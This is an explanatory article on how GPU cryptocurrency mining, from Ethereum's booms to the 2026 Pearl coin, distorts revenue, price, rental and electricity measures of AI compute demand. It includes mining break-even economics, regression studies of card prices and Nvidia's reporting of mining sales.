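# Whether cryptocurrency mining distorts measures of AI compute and chip demand

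## GPUs, cryptocurrency mining and the measures of AI compute

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images in video games. GPUs now train and run most AI models, and since 2010 people have also used them to mine cryptocurrencies, which means doing heavy computation in return for newly issued coins. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the GPU market, sells to gamers, AI developers and miners, and cannot always tell which of them has bought a card.

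Few AI companies publish how many chips they own or how heavily they use them, so outsiders estimate the growth of AI computing from indirect measures such as chip makers' sales, chip prices and data centres' electricity use. Cryptocurrency mining also affects these measures. When coin prices rise, miners buy and rent GPUs in large numbers, and outsiders may mistake this for AI activity.

### Why one chip serves both

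A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, spends most of its time on matrix multiplication, which means multiplying tables of numbers. If one layer of the network holds a table of learned numbers W and receives a list of inputs x, its first output is W₁₁x₁ + W₁₂x₂ + W₁₃x₃ and so on, and its second is W₂₁x₁ + W₂₂x₂ and so on. No output in the layer depends on any other, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can compute thousands of them at once. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, computes them largely in sequence. According to *AI Chips*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, AI calculations suit special hardware because they are identical, predictable and independent of one another, and because they tolerate low-precision numbers. Such hardware is tens to thousands of times faster and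 more efficient than CPUs.

Proof-of-work mining also suits GPUs. A blockchain is a shared ledger that grows in batches called blocks, and in a proof-of-work network computers compete to add the next block and collect new coins. Ethereum, for years the main coin that people mined on GPUs, worked this way. Its documentation page *Mining algorithms* describes miners searching for a number, called a nonce, that produces a result below a threshold when run through a hash function. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can predict the output, so miners can only try one nonce after another. Because each attempt is independent, a GPU can make thousands at once.

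### Hash rate, difficulty and the move to ASICs

The hash rate is the number of attempts per second, for one device or for a whole network. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the network makes H attempts per second, a new block appears on average every 1/(pH) seconds. Adding machines would shorten that interval, so the network's software lowers the threshold, and with it p, as H grows. This setting is called the difficulty. Bitcoin aims for one block every ten minutes, however much hardware joins. Since the difficulty and the arrival times of blocks are public, anyone can estimate H, but they cannot tell directly from H how many machines are mining or what kind they are.

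Difficulty also governs what a miner earns. The network issues a set number of coins per block, so a card that supplies a given fraction of the total hash rate receives, on average, the same fraction of the coins. Pearl, a coin launched in 2026, was priced at $0.56 on 22 June, when its network ran at 29.14 exahashes per second (EH/s, or 10¹⁸ attempts per second), according to MiningBoard's *Pearl Mining Hardware*, a page that tracks miners' income. An RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card, made $5.71 a day after electricity. By 14 November, according to MiningBoard's *PearlHash*, the price had reached $1.54 and the hash rate 83.66 EH/s. The hash rate had risen roughly in step with the price, the reward per block had shrunk a little, and the same card now made $3.94 a day.

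How well a GPU competes in this race depends on the hash function. Bitcoin's, called SHA-256, is a long chain of additions, rotations and logical operations. For each one, a GPU has to fetch and decode an instruction, read the data from its registers and execute the step, which takes time and power. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip built for a single task, can perform the same step with a handful of transistors if it is designed only for SHA-256. *EIP-1057*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, puts the potential gain of an ASIC over a GPU at about 1,000 times for SHA-256. GPUs could not compete with that, and Taylor (2017) traces Bitcoin's hardware from homemade GPU machines to data centres full of ASICs. Some companies also make ASICs for AI, but a Bitcoin ASIC can compute only Bitcoin's hash, so it cannot run a neural network.

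Ethereum's designers tried to keep specialized chips (ASICs) from displacing GPUs in mining their coin as well. Each attempt in their algorithm, Ethash, has to read scattered pieces of a dataset too large to fit on the processor, so memory speed sets the pace and extra arithmetic units add little. Chip makers have already spent billions of dollars making ordinary memory fast, which leaves ASIC designers little to improve. An Ethash ASIC could drop most of a GPU and keep only a memory connection and a small calculating engine, which the proposal estimates would roughly double efficiency. The gains for other coins fell in between, at about 100 times for the Equihash algorithm and 50 times for CryptoNight.

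A twofold advantage was still enough to attract some ASIC manufacturers. The proposal estimated that ASICs might account for as much as 40% of Ethereum's network, but its backers had a reason to stress the threat because they wanted support for a new algorithm better suited to GPUs. Ethereum never adopted that algorithm and kept Ethash for as long as it had miners. Most of the world's GPU mining became concentrated on Ethereum.

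### Three waves of GPU mining

Cryptocurrency miners rushed to buy graphics cards around 2013, before AI developers were buying GPUs in large numbers. Three later waves of mining demand overlapped with the growth of AI computing.

The first wave ran through 2017 and into 2018. Peddie (2018), in *Crypto-Mining's Impact on PC Sales*, put the number of graphics boards used for mining in 2017 at 2.23 million, in a year when manufacturers shipped 262 million PCs. Average board prices were flat or falling slightly until about the last quarter of 2016, after which midrange and high-end boards became sharply more expensive. Gamers also mined when they were not playing, so boards could not be cleanly separated into mining and gaming cards. Peddie warned in February 2018 that if coin prices dropped far enough, miners would throw their boards away or sell them on eBay, and that the second-hand supply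 would take one or two quarters' worth of sales from the makers. Coin prices fell for much of that year, and the wave ended.

The second mining boom began in late 2020. Ethereum miners took in more than $2 billion in May 2021, according to The Block's *Nvidia* (2021). That spring, Nvidia acknowledged that mining had lifted its gaming revenue but called the extent "hard to determine". It tried to separate the gaming and mining markets by slowing mining on some of its gaming cards and selling a different card, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), for mining only.

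This wave ended on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake, in which people who add blocks put up coins as security instead of competing through computation. Consensys' *Ethereum blockchain eliminates 99.99% of its carbon footprint overnight* (2022) puts the network's electricity use at nearly 23 million megawatt-hours a year before the switch, an average draw of about 2.6 gigawatts, and just over 2,600 megawatt-hours a year after it. Consensys, which builds Ethereum software and commissioned the estimate, had an interest in showing a large reduction, but electricity use certainly fell because the mining stopped. The coins that GPU owners could still mine paid too little to keep most of those cards busy.

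Pearl set off the third wave. Its proof of work consists of matrix multiplication, the same arithmetic that AI models use. Komargodski and Weinstein (2026), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, set out the founders' idea that people already running AI models could earn coins from the same calculations. The network went live on 27 April 2026, and on 15 May Together AI, a company that rents out AI computing, announced a partnership. According to Philpot (2026), in *Pearl (PRL)*, exchange listings and a rush of miners followed in the last days of May. Most of these miners rented RTX 4090 and 5090 cards by the hour from online marketplaces instead of buying hardware, and Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026) judged a repeat of the old card shortages unlikely for that reason.

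*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) estimated the network's hash rate at 24 EH/s around the end of May, equivalent to about 320,000 GPUs drawing 112 megawatts. That is about 4% of Ethereum's power draw before the switch. The rush lasted longer than Tom's Hardware expected when it called the episode short-lived. By mid-November the hash rate was three and a half times Basu's figure, and NOCK, a second coin with the same algorithm, had another 13.86 EH/s.

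### Five measures of AI compute

Forecasters rely mainly on five kinds of figure.

- Analysts read vendor revenue, above all the sales that Nvidia reports each quarter, as a gauge of how much the world is spending on AI chips.
- Price-performance trends track how much calculating speed a dollar buys, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and forecasters extend them to estimate what a future AI training run will cost.
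- Counts of chips in use, often converted into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, indicate how much AI computing capacity exists and who holds it.
- Hourly rental prices show how tight the supply of AI computing is from one week to the next.
- Electricity use gives a ceiling on how much hardware can be running, and planners use it to project what AI will demand of the power grid.

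GPU mining can affect all five measures. A miner who buys a card adds to the maker's revenue and pushes up the price for other buyers. The card also adds to any count that starts from total sales and, once running, to electricity use. A miner who rents a card pushes up the hourly rate but doesn't affect sales figures, at least at first. The third wave has therefore appeared first in rental markets, whereas the first two appeared in shops. Basu found that rental prices for cheaper GPUs on the marketplace Vast.ai rose 38% in the two weeks after the public release of Pearl's mining software. Bitcoin's ASICs take no GPUs off the market and directly affect only the electricity measure, although they also use factory capacity that could have gone to other chips.

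### When mining distorts a measure

Mining distorts a measure when it changes the measure's value and readers attribute the change to AI. In the Vast.ai case, the price was correct, because people renting a card that month paid it. But it would be wrong to conclude that AI developers' demand had suddenly risen 38%, or that their demand alone had moved the price.

For a measure that adds things up, such as revenue or electricity, simple algebra shows how large the error can be. Suppose a total M consists of an AI part A and a mining part, and let s be mining's share of the total. Then A = (1 − s)M, and a reader who takes M for A overstates the level of AI activity. Growth is a separate matter. Between two dates the total changes by the factor

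M₂/M₁ = (A₂/A₁) × (1 − s₁)/(1 − s₂).

If mining's share stays the same, the last fraction equals one, and the growth rate is right even though both levels are too high. If the share changes, the growth rate is wrong. For example, if AI spending grows by 50% in a year while mining goes from nothing to a fifth of the total, the total grows by 87.5%. If AI spending grows by another 50% the next year and all the miners leave, the total grows by only 20%. AI spending grew at the same rate in both years, but the series shows a boom followed by a sharp slowdown.

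By the same arithmetic, a combined total can misdate a turning point in AI demand. If AI had grown by 20% in the year the miners left, the total would still have fallen by 4%, suggesting a downturn in AI that never happened. Something similar plausibly happened in 2022. Ethereum's miners stopped buying cards by September, and the release of ChatGPT in November set off a new surge of AI investment. Any series that combined mining and AI demand would have shown that surge starting from a trough that had little to do with AI, making AI's growth look steeper than it was.

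Prices do not add up in this way, and the direction of the error depends on what they are used to measure. When miners bid up the price of a card, a dollar buys fewer FLOP/s, and hardware progress looks slower than it is. If the same high price is taken as a sign of AI demand, it makes that demand look higher than it is. Both errors reverse after a crash, when used cards flood the market. Nvidia warned investors in 2021, in the filing that The Block quotes, that Ethereum's switch might increase resales of its GPUs and reduce demand for new ones, so mining can also reduce a vendor's sales after the miners have gone.

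Mining can also affect AI activity itself, not just measures of it. Breunig, in *Will Surging Crypto Prices Damper Interest in AI?*, argues that the second wave drew hobbyist GPU programmers away from AI, citing a drop in Google searches for the AI programming libraries TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch between the end of 2020 and the start of 2022. Search counts are weak evidence, since interest in a library can fall for many reasons. If the argument is right, though, AI activity was growing more slowly in those years while GPU sales suggested the opposite.

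It is also unsafe to correct for mining by ignoring gaming cards altogether. In September 2026 Digitec's *Are AI companies buying gaming graphics cards by the pallet now?* (2026) described photographs that appeared to show AI server builders unpacking RTX 5090s in bulk. The article doubted that all the pictures were genuine, but it also reported that the price of one model of the card had risen from 2,800 Swiss francs at its launch in February 2025 to more than 5,300. A month later VGC's *Nvidia has reportedly stopped producing RTX 5090 cards* (2026) put street prices at $4,000 to $5,000 or more, against $1,999 at launch, and attributed the rise to AI buyers. Nvidia's licence terms forbid the use of these gaming cards in servers except for cryptocurrency mining, so it was once reasonable to guess that a rack full of them belonged to a miner. An analyst who still makes that guess will now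 exclude some AI demand along with the mining.

Pearl further blurs the line between mining and AI work because a single calculation can serve both. When a GPU earns coins from the same matrix multiplication that answers a paying customer's AI query, it should be included in measures of AI compute. Together AI has offered a service of this kind since May. But the network also accepts multiplications of random numbers, and Basu found no trace of AI code in the most widely used mining program. A GPU running that program does the same kind of arithmetic as AI but produces nothing for AI, so its power draw and rental bill can't be used to identify it as a mining GPU.

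## How mining and AI work compete for the same GPU

The owner of a GPU can earn money by mining with it or by renting it out for AI work. A GPU can't do both at once, except with coins like Pearl, whose mining calculation can double as AI work. Kurtulmus and Daniel (2018), in *Trustless Machine Learning Contracts*, imagined a market in which owners could switch their hardware at any moment to whichever job paid more.

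### What an hour of mining pays

Suppose a card makes h attempts per second in a network that makes H. The network issues c coins an hour, a coin sells for P dollars, and the card draws w kilowatts of power at e dollars per kilowatt-hour. An hour of mining then earns, on average,

m = (h/H) × c × P − w × e.

The first term is the card's share of the hash rate, multiplied by the value of the coins paid out in that hour. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price* (2025) has the same income term for Bitcoin, but adds the fees users pay to have their transactions recorded. For Ethereum, c must also include these fees.

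If an AI user offers r dollars an hour for the card, the owner keeps r − w × e after paying for electricity, so mining is more profitable when m is larger than that. If both jobs use the same power, the electricity cost cancels out and the owner only has to compare the value of the coins with the rent. If nobody wants to rent the card, mining is worthwhile whenever m is above zero, so the electricity cost matters again.

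According to Ashraf (2021), in *CoreWeave Raises $50M in New Funds From Magnetar Capital*, the GPU rental company CoreWeave mined Ethereum's coin, ether, with whatever computing power its cloud customers left unused, and this made it one of the largest Ethereum miners in North America. This kind of mining takes no chips away from AI users, but it raises the return on every GPU the company buys, so it can lead to more purchases than AI customers alone would justify.

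Other GPU owners had no AI customers. A post in *GPU instances cost 5x less than AWS!*, a thread on the forum of the fast.ai deep-learning course, quotes a student who needed GPUs to train neural networks and had a friend mining Ethereum on Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti gaming cards. The student paid the friend twice what the cards earned from mining, which was still far less than Amazon's cloud service charged. He later built a marketplace for miners' cards, with prices from $0.25 an hour. AI work would have paid the friend better than mining all along, but he had no way to find customers. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai now connect card owners with AI customers, so mining and AI compete for consumer cards more directly than they used to.

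### Difficulty and the break-even point

When a coin's price doubles, the income term in the formula doubles at once, because H has not yet changed. Gamers then start mining with their idle cards, and other people buy cards to mine. H rises, the network raises the difficulty, and each card's share of the coins shrinks. Economists call this free entry. In *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026), computing power joins a network as long as mining earns an expected profit and leaves when it makes a loss, so in the long run expected revenue equals expected cost.

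Let k be the hourly cost of mining with one more card, counting electricity and the purchase price spread over the card's useful life. Entry stops when (h/H) × c × P = k. If all the cards are alike, H/h is simply the number of cards that are mining, N, so

N = cP/k.

The number of cards therefore depends on how many dollars the network pays out and on what a card costs to own and run. *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining* (Ma, Gans and Tourky, 2018) reaches the same conclusion by modeling mining as a race, in which free entry alone determines how many resources go into mining for a given reward. *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* (Prat and Walter, 2021) accurately forecasts the network's computing power from Bitcoin's dollar price.

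AI affects this equation only through k. For someone who already has a card and could rent it out, the cost of mining is the rent given up, so strong AI demand keeps cards out of mining. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that on-demand rental capacity was sold out across all GPU types in early 2026, despite price rises. A coin launched in that market had to pay miners more to attract cards than it would have when many cards were idle.

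### Why mining demand comes in bursts

Apart from replacements, miners buy new cards only when the number of cards that can mine without losing money grows. Suppose a network pays out $60 million a day and a card costs $6 a day to own and run, so the break-even number is 10 million cards. If the coin's price doubles and the daily cost per card stays the same, the break-even number becomes 20 million, and miners buy 10 million cards over the following months. After that they buy only replacements, even if the price stays high. If the price falls back, they buy nothing and may sell 10 million used cards. All of this can happen without any change in AI developers' purchases.

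Purchases also stop before mining does. A miner who already owns a card can keep earning as long as the coins cover the electricity, but a buyer also has to recover the purchase price. The Block's *A look at the trends driving down GPU prices* (2022) reports that Ethereum's hash rate rose by about 107 terahashes per second (TH/s, or 10¹² attempts per second) between 1 January and 2 May 2022. This was roughly half the daily pace of 2021, so miners were still adding cards, but fewer of them. Over nearly the same period, the average selling price of more than 40 GPU models fell from $760 to $453. Mark D'Aria, whose company resold used GPUs and supplied the price data, said that owners were losing more on the value of their cards than they earned by mining. An RTX 3080 that sold for $1,942 on 5 December sold for $1,082 on 17 April, a loss of about $6.50 a day.

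Delays between cryptocurrency price changes and miners' responses make the timing of mining demand harder to determine. Ghebali, Muntha and Wu (2019), in *Economics of Mining Bitcoin*, found that Bitcoin's hash rate followed its price with a lag of about 200 days. GPU miners may have reacted faster because they could buy cards in shops, while Bitcoin miners have to order ASICs from a few makers. Even so, some cards bought in response to a price rise can arrive after the price has started to fall. Nvidia told investors in May 2021 that demand from miners was "likely to continue to change quickly", and that swings in the cryptocurrency market could affect its ability to estimate demand, according to The Block.

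### Ethereum in May 2021

Ethereum miners had their best month in May 2021. They took in $2.35 billion, according to The Block's *Ethereum's adjusted on-chain volume, miner revenues reached new highs in May* (2021), of which $1.03 billion came from transaction fees. For the hash rate, CoinDesk's *Ethereum Hashrate Reaches All-Time High* (2021) gives two readings for 19 May, 632.8 TH/s from the data site Etherscan and 604.5 TH/s from OKLink. At 600 TH/s, or 600 million megahashes per second (MH/s), the sum runs as follows:

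- $2.35 billion ÷ 31 days ≈ $76 million a day
- $76 million ÷ 600 million MH/s ≈ $0.126 a day for each MH/s
- $0.126 × 95 MH/s ≈ $12 a day, or 50 cents an hour, for a card that does 95 MH/s

The round figure of $2 billion often used for that month gives $0.11 per MH/s and a little over $10 a day. Both results are slightly low because they use 600 TH/s, which was near the month's peak and above its average. The RTX 3080 ran at about this speed. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, gives its hash rate as 97.88 MH/s and its income on 2 September 2021 as $11.75, close to the daily estimate for May.

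Electricity took little of this income. *Ethereum Emissions* (2021) calculated that miners' GPUs averaged 0.337 MH/s per watt in November 2021. At that rate a 95 MH/s card draws about 280 watts, which costs around 70 cents a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and left the owner with about $11.30 a day. If income had stayed at that level, an RTX 3080 bought at Nvidia's suggested price of $699 would have paid for itself in two months. Shops had almost none at that price, and The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage* reported that the card fetched up to $2,400. Even at $2,400, it would have paid for itself in seven months. When makers cannot supply more cards, N cannot rise to its break-even level, so miners bid up the price of the cards until k rises instead.

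GPU rents from other years show what AI users might have offered in 2021. The fast.ai thread's $0.25 an hour was the lowest price on a marketplace of consumer cards, mostly GTX 1080 Ti and 1060 models, and an RTX 3080 earned twice that from mining in May 2021. Data-centre chips rented for much more. According to *MosaicBERT* (2023), an A100, Nvidia's main AI chip of that generation, rented for between $1.10 and $5.00 an hour in mid-2023. To earn $1.10 an hour from Ethereum at May 2021 rates, a chip would have needed about 210 MH/s, while the fastest gaming card in Wilson's list, the RTX 3090, did 121. Rents in 2021 may have differed, but the gap is wide enough that an A100 owner with a paying AI customer had little reason to mine, even when mining was the better use of an RTX 3080.

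By the autumn, higher mining difficulty had reduced the income from each card. On 2 November, according to The Block's *Ethereum hash rate sets all-time high as price surges* (2021), ether was trading at about $4,465, a little above its May peak, and the hash rate had reached 747 TH/s. Miners had earned $1.85 billion in October, which works out at about $0.08 per MH/s per day, or $7.60 a day for a 95 MH/s card. Total revenue had fallen by a fifth and the hash rate had risen by a quarter, so a card's income had fallen by more than a third.

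The hash rate had also fallen sharply in between, to about 465 TH/s in July. Compass Mining, a mining-services company, mainly blamed the drop in ether's price and network activity, along with Chinese miners switching off machines. CoinDesk put more weight on China's crackdown on mining, which followed a government statement on 21 May. CoinDesk's explanation fits the break-even formula better. Half of May's income would still have been $6 a day, against 70 cents of electricity, so few owners would have had a financial reason to switch off their cards. Compass Mining's own figures also show that most of the computing power that left three large mining pools left after the province of Sichuan banned mining. The July low did not mean that miners' demand for GPUs had collapsed, since the hash rate passed its old record in September.

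### Single cards and linked clusters

Mining and AI work depend on different features of a GPU. Developers training a large model split the work across many chips that constantly exchange partial results, so they pay extra for fast links between the chips and for large memories. Cards that mine exchange nothing with one another and need only an ordinary internet connection to learn about new blocks and report solutions. Fast links raise the rent r that an AI user will pay for a chip but leave its hash rate h unchanged, so the better connected a cluster is, the more its owner would lose by mining with it.

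On 15 November 2021, the RTX 3070, a gaming card with 8 GB of memory, made up 17% of the Nvidia cards managed by the mining software HiveOS, according to *Ethereum Emissions*. The AMD Radeon RX 580, a cheap 8 GB card from 2017, made up 33% of the AMD cards. Nobody would build a large AI training cluster out of RX 580s, but a miner could add them one at a time. Karakostas, Kiayias and colleagues point out in *Cryptocurrency Egalitarianism* (2019) that where ASICs offer little advantage, miners expand by buying more ordinary hardware, and their returns grow in proportion to the money they spend.

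Some AI work uses the same gaming cards as mining. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a laboratory that trained a small language model on a cluster of RTX 5090 gaming cards because they gave about 2.7 times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. The cards have less memory and lack NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, but the laboratory judged the saving worth it. Projects like this compete with miners for cards, and so do the many AI users who rent a single GPU to run or adapt a model.

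### How the demand spreads to other chips

Mining demand for one kind of card can raise the price of another, because buyers switch to substitutes. A gamer who cannot find an RTX 3080 may buy an RTX 3070, and a laboratory priced out of gaming cards may rent data-centre chips. *Exploiting Block Coordinate Descent for Cost-Effective LLM Model Training* (2025) lists rents at Chinese providers of $0.19 to $0.50 an hour for an RTX 4090 and $1.12 to $2.25 for an A100. Given that gap, a modest rise in the price of gaming cards would push few AI users to an A100. The spillover is probably strongest between similar cards and weaker between gaming cards and data-centre chips.

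Mining can also compete with AI for the components used to make GPUs. Peddie names the high-speed GDDR6 memory on gaming cards as a reason Ethereum miners wanted them in *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*. Every card a miner buys uses memory that could have gone into another card. Nvidia's A100 and H100 use a different type, high-bandwidth memory, so a shortage of GDDR6 affects them only if memory makers switch production from one type to the other.

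Mining and AI can also compete for factory capacity. Marketplace's *Cryptocurrency miners snap up so many computer chips* (2021) reported that one overstretched foundry in Taiwan made most graphics chips. That foundry, TSMC, made AMD's graphics chips and Nvidia's A100 AI chip, but Samsung made the chips for Nvidia's RTX 30 gaming cards in South Korea. A miner who bought an RTX 3080 therefore did not take factory capacity from Nvidia's AI chips, but one who bought an AMD card may have.

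### Regressions of card prices on coin prices

The Economist wrote that second-hand card prices moved "nearly in lockstep" with Ethereum's. Wilson tested the link using daily prices for four Nvidia models between 3 June and 1 September 2021 from StockX, a resale site that handles only unused cards. In his simple model, when miners set a card's price, it equals the income they expect from the card and rises with ether's price. If gamers or other users outbid them, ether's price should have no effect. He expected miners to set the price only for the cards that cost least per unit of hash rate, the RTX 3080 and the RTX 3060 Ti.

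He then regressed each card's daily price change on ether's daily return, using 90 days of data and then 184 days. The table gives the change in card price associated with a 1% rise in ether on the same day. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 95% level.

| Card | Average resale price, June–Sept 2021 | Share of launch price | Effect, 3 June–1 Sept | Effect, 3 June–4 Dec |
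|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | $1,661 | 238% | 0.22%* | 0.15%* |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $1,027 | 257% | 0.19%* | 0.03% |
| RTX 3070 | $1,103 | 221% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| RTX 3090 | $2,308 | 154% | 0.08% | 0.04% |

The shorter sample shows the pattern Wilson predicted, and he attributes the weaker link in the longer one to Ethereum's approaching switch away from mining. The gap between the estimates for the RTX 3080 and the RTX 3070 is 0.16, with a standard error of roughly 0.13 judging by the reported t-statistics, so the data do not clearly show that the two cards behaved differently. Ether's movements accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the RTX 3080's daily price. Wilson's model also implies that a 1% rise in ether should raise the price of a miner's card by 1%, several times what he found. One reason may be that the model holds the number of coins per unit of hash rate fixed, whereas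 miners know that a higher ether price will attract competitors. Another may be that sellers take more than a day to adjust their prices.

In *Analyzing the correlation between the cryptocurrency market and the computational market*, Torres-González (2025) reports that graphics card prices adjusted slowly to the price of ether. He compared ether with Amazon's daily prices for one AMD card, the RX 6700 XT, in the United States, Germany and Japan from April 2021 to April 2022. He tested for cointegration, in which two series that each wander unpredictably keep returning to a stable relation. In the long run, a 1% rise in ether went with a rise in the card's price of 0.31% in the United States, 0.33% in Germany and 0.60% in Japan. The same-day effect was not significant in any country. Card prices closed between 8% and 14% of any gap from the long-run relation each day. Ether's highest price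 in the sample was 2.7 times its lowest. At the long-run rates, a rise of that size corresponds to a card price 36% higher in the United States and 80% higher in Japan.

The long-run figures need caution too. By his own tests, the German and Japanese card prices did not wander in the way that cointegration assumes. For the United States, he compares his test statistic of −3.2 with a threshold of −2.87, which is meant for a single observed series. The standard threshold for a relation estimated from the data is stricter, at about −3.34, and the American result does not reach it. He also cites a regression by Islam and colleagues (2021) in which ether's price alone explained 79.6% of the variation in the price of an older AMD card, the RX 570. Two prices that rise together over a year can produce such a fit without any causal connection.

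Neither study can separate mining from everything else that moved card prices in 2021. Gamers, the pandemic and a worldwide chip shortage all pushed prices up while ether was high, and supply recovered as ether fell. Industry insiders disagreed in 2022 about why GPU prices were falling. D'Aria mainly credited miners leaving, while Ethan Vera, of the mining company Luxor, thought supply chains and weak demand from other buyers explained most of it. Comparing mining cards with similar cards that are useless for mining would help, because a general shortage should affect both. *Predicting crypto-currencies using sparse non-Gaussian state space models* (2018) built a measure of this kind from Amazon prices, but used it to forecast coin prices. Wilson and Torres-González also studied only gaming cards, so their estimates cannot be used to correct the price of an A100 or the rent of a cluster.

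## Mining money in Nvidia's and AMD's reported sales

Coin prices give only a rough idea of how many cards miners bought. In 2017–18 and again in 2021, Nvidia sold special cards for mining and reported the revenue from them to investors. But miners could also use ordinary gaming cards, and Nvidia never said how many of those they bought. An analyst who wants to remove mining from Nvidia's sales can therefore subtract only the revenue that Nvidia labelled as mining.

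### How Nvidia and AMD divide their sales

During both mining booms, Nvidia reported its revenue by market platform. Gaming covered GeForce cards for desktops and laptops, and chips for game consoles. Data Center covered AI chips such as the A100 and, from 2020, networking equipment. Professional Visualization covered graphics cards for workstations, and Automotive covered chips for cars. Everything else went into OEM and Other. An OEM, or original equipment manufacturer, is a company that builds other firms' parts into its own products.

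According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) against Nvidia, the company assigned products to platforms by how it designed and marketed them, regardless of how buyers used them. A miner's purchase of an RTX 3080 therefore counted as Gaming revenue, while a purchase of a mining card counted as OEM and Other revenue. Neither counted as data-centre revenue.

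Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2022, the year with the most detailed mining figures, ran from February 2021 to January 2022.

AMD did not report mining sales separately. Until 2022 its Computing and Graphics segment combined PC processors, gaming cards and the few data-centre GPUs it sold, so miners' purchases and AI purchases were counted in the same total. AMD's executives estimated that mining made up about 10% of the whole company's revenue in the first quarter of 2018, or roughly $165 million out of $1.65 billion, and about 6% in the second, or $105 million out of $1.76 billion. By the third quarter they called it negligible. AMD's total revenue grew by 7% between the first two quarters, but by about 11% excluding the estimated mining sales. Since 2022 AMD has reported a data-centre segment, which excludes gaming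 cards but combines AI GPUs with ordinary server processors.

### What Nvidia left out in 2017

Ether rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later. Nvidia's sales staff, particularly in China, reported that miners were behind much of the new demand for gaming cards. Senior managers wanted to sell to miners while keeping enough cards for gamers, so Nvidia launched its first line of mining cards and marketed them to large mining operations.

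The SEC's case concerned the second and third quarters of Nvidia's fiscal 2018, which ended in July and October 2017. Gaming revenue grew 52% year over year in the second quarter and 25% in the third. In its quarterly reports, Nvidia told investors that mining was a significant element of its OEM sales, which it knew from its sales of mining cards. It did not disclose that mining was also a significant factor in the growth of Gaming, then its largest platform, although its staff had information suggesting this.

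The SEC found that this combination gave a false impression, because investors who read about mining under OEM could reasonably suppose that Gaming had grown without it. Analysts had been asking Nvidia's managers about mining's effect on Gaming because they wanted to know whether the growth would last. Nvidia acknowledged that effect in its annual report in February 2018. In May 2022 it agreed to pay a $5.5 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. The rules the SEC applied can be broken through negligence alone, so the order does not establish that Nvidia meant to deceive investors.

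The order gives no figure for the missing sales. Nvidia's staff had made estimates "using various assumptions", and the SEC concluded from them only that mining was a significant factor, which leaves a wide range of possible sales. If miners bought no gaming cards in mid-2016 and accounted for a quarter of the 52% growth, they bought about 9% of Nvidia's gaming products in the quarter to July 2017. If they accounted for three-quarters of the growth, they bought about 26%. Outsiders, including investors who sued Nvidia, have tried to narrow the range with their own estimates.

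### The $289 million quarter

Nvidia first gave a figure for its sales to miners in May 2018, when it reported selling them $289 million of GPUs in the quarter to April (King and Wittenstein, *Nvidia Falls After Predicting a Decline in Crypto Chip Buying*, Bloomberg). AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Record Q1 FY 2019 Results* (2018) reports that these sales were part of an OEM line worth $387 million, so miners accounted for about three-quarters of a category that most readers would associate with computer makers.

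Total revenue that quarter was $3.21 billion, so the mining share was 9%. Fortune (2018) reported that investors were debating whether growing sales to data centres could offset a fall in sales to miners. Data-centre revenue was $701 million that quarter, so it would have had to grow by 41% to replace all the revenue from mining cards.

Mining sales also raised Nvidia's growth rate. Total revenue was 66% higher than a year earlier, but only about 51% higher without the mining cards, assuming that Nvidia had sold almost none the year before. Data-centre revenue rose by 71%. Total revenue growth was fairly close to data-centre growth, but partly by coincidence, because mining sales made up for slower growth elsewhere.

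Nobody can make the same correction for growth from one quarter to the next. In Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2019 Earnings Call* (2018), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that revenue had risen 10% since the previous quarter. Correcting that figure would require mining's share of revenue in both quarters, and Nvidia had published it for only one.

Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter is easier to correct. The company expected mining sales to fall by two-thirds, to a little under $100 million, and total revenue to fall by 3%, to about $3.1 billion. Excluding mining cards, the forecast implied a rise of about 3%. Someone using total revenue to gauge AI demand would have seen a small decline, even though Nvidia expected the rest of its business to grow. Mining sales ultimately fell much further than forecast, to about $18 million in the quarter ending July 2018.

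The $289 million did not include all of miners' spending. The trade publication The Next Platform reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had conceded that the company's OEM division could not meet miners' demand and that many miners had bought GeForce cards instead. The publication guessed that miners' total spending might have reached $350 million.

### Mining cards and throttled gaming cards

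When ether's price rose again in late 2020, Nvidia tried harder to separate miners from gamers by launching a new range of mining cards, again called CMPs, in early 2021. In Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call* (2021), Kress told investors that these cards did not meet the specifications for a GeForce card, so making them did not reduce the supply for gamers. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia is Raking in the Money, but are Earnings Inflated?*, published in May 2021, added that the mining cards used an older generation of chips made by TSMC, while Samsung made the new gaming chips. Gamers could not use the mining cards, so a crash in coin prices would not flood the second-hand market with them.

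Nvidia also made its gaming cards worse at mining. The first was the RTX 3060, which was supposed to mine Ethereum at half its normal speed, but SemiAnalysis noted that people quickly broke the restriction. In May 2021 Nvidia announced that newly made RTX 3080, RTX 3070 and RTX 3060 Ti cards would also mine at half speed. These cards, labelled LHR for Lite Hash Rate, made up more than 80% of GeForce shipments from its newest generation in the quarter to August 2021, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. By the following quarter nearly all of that generation's desktop cards had the limit.

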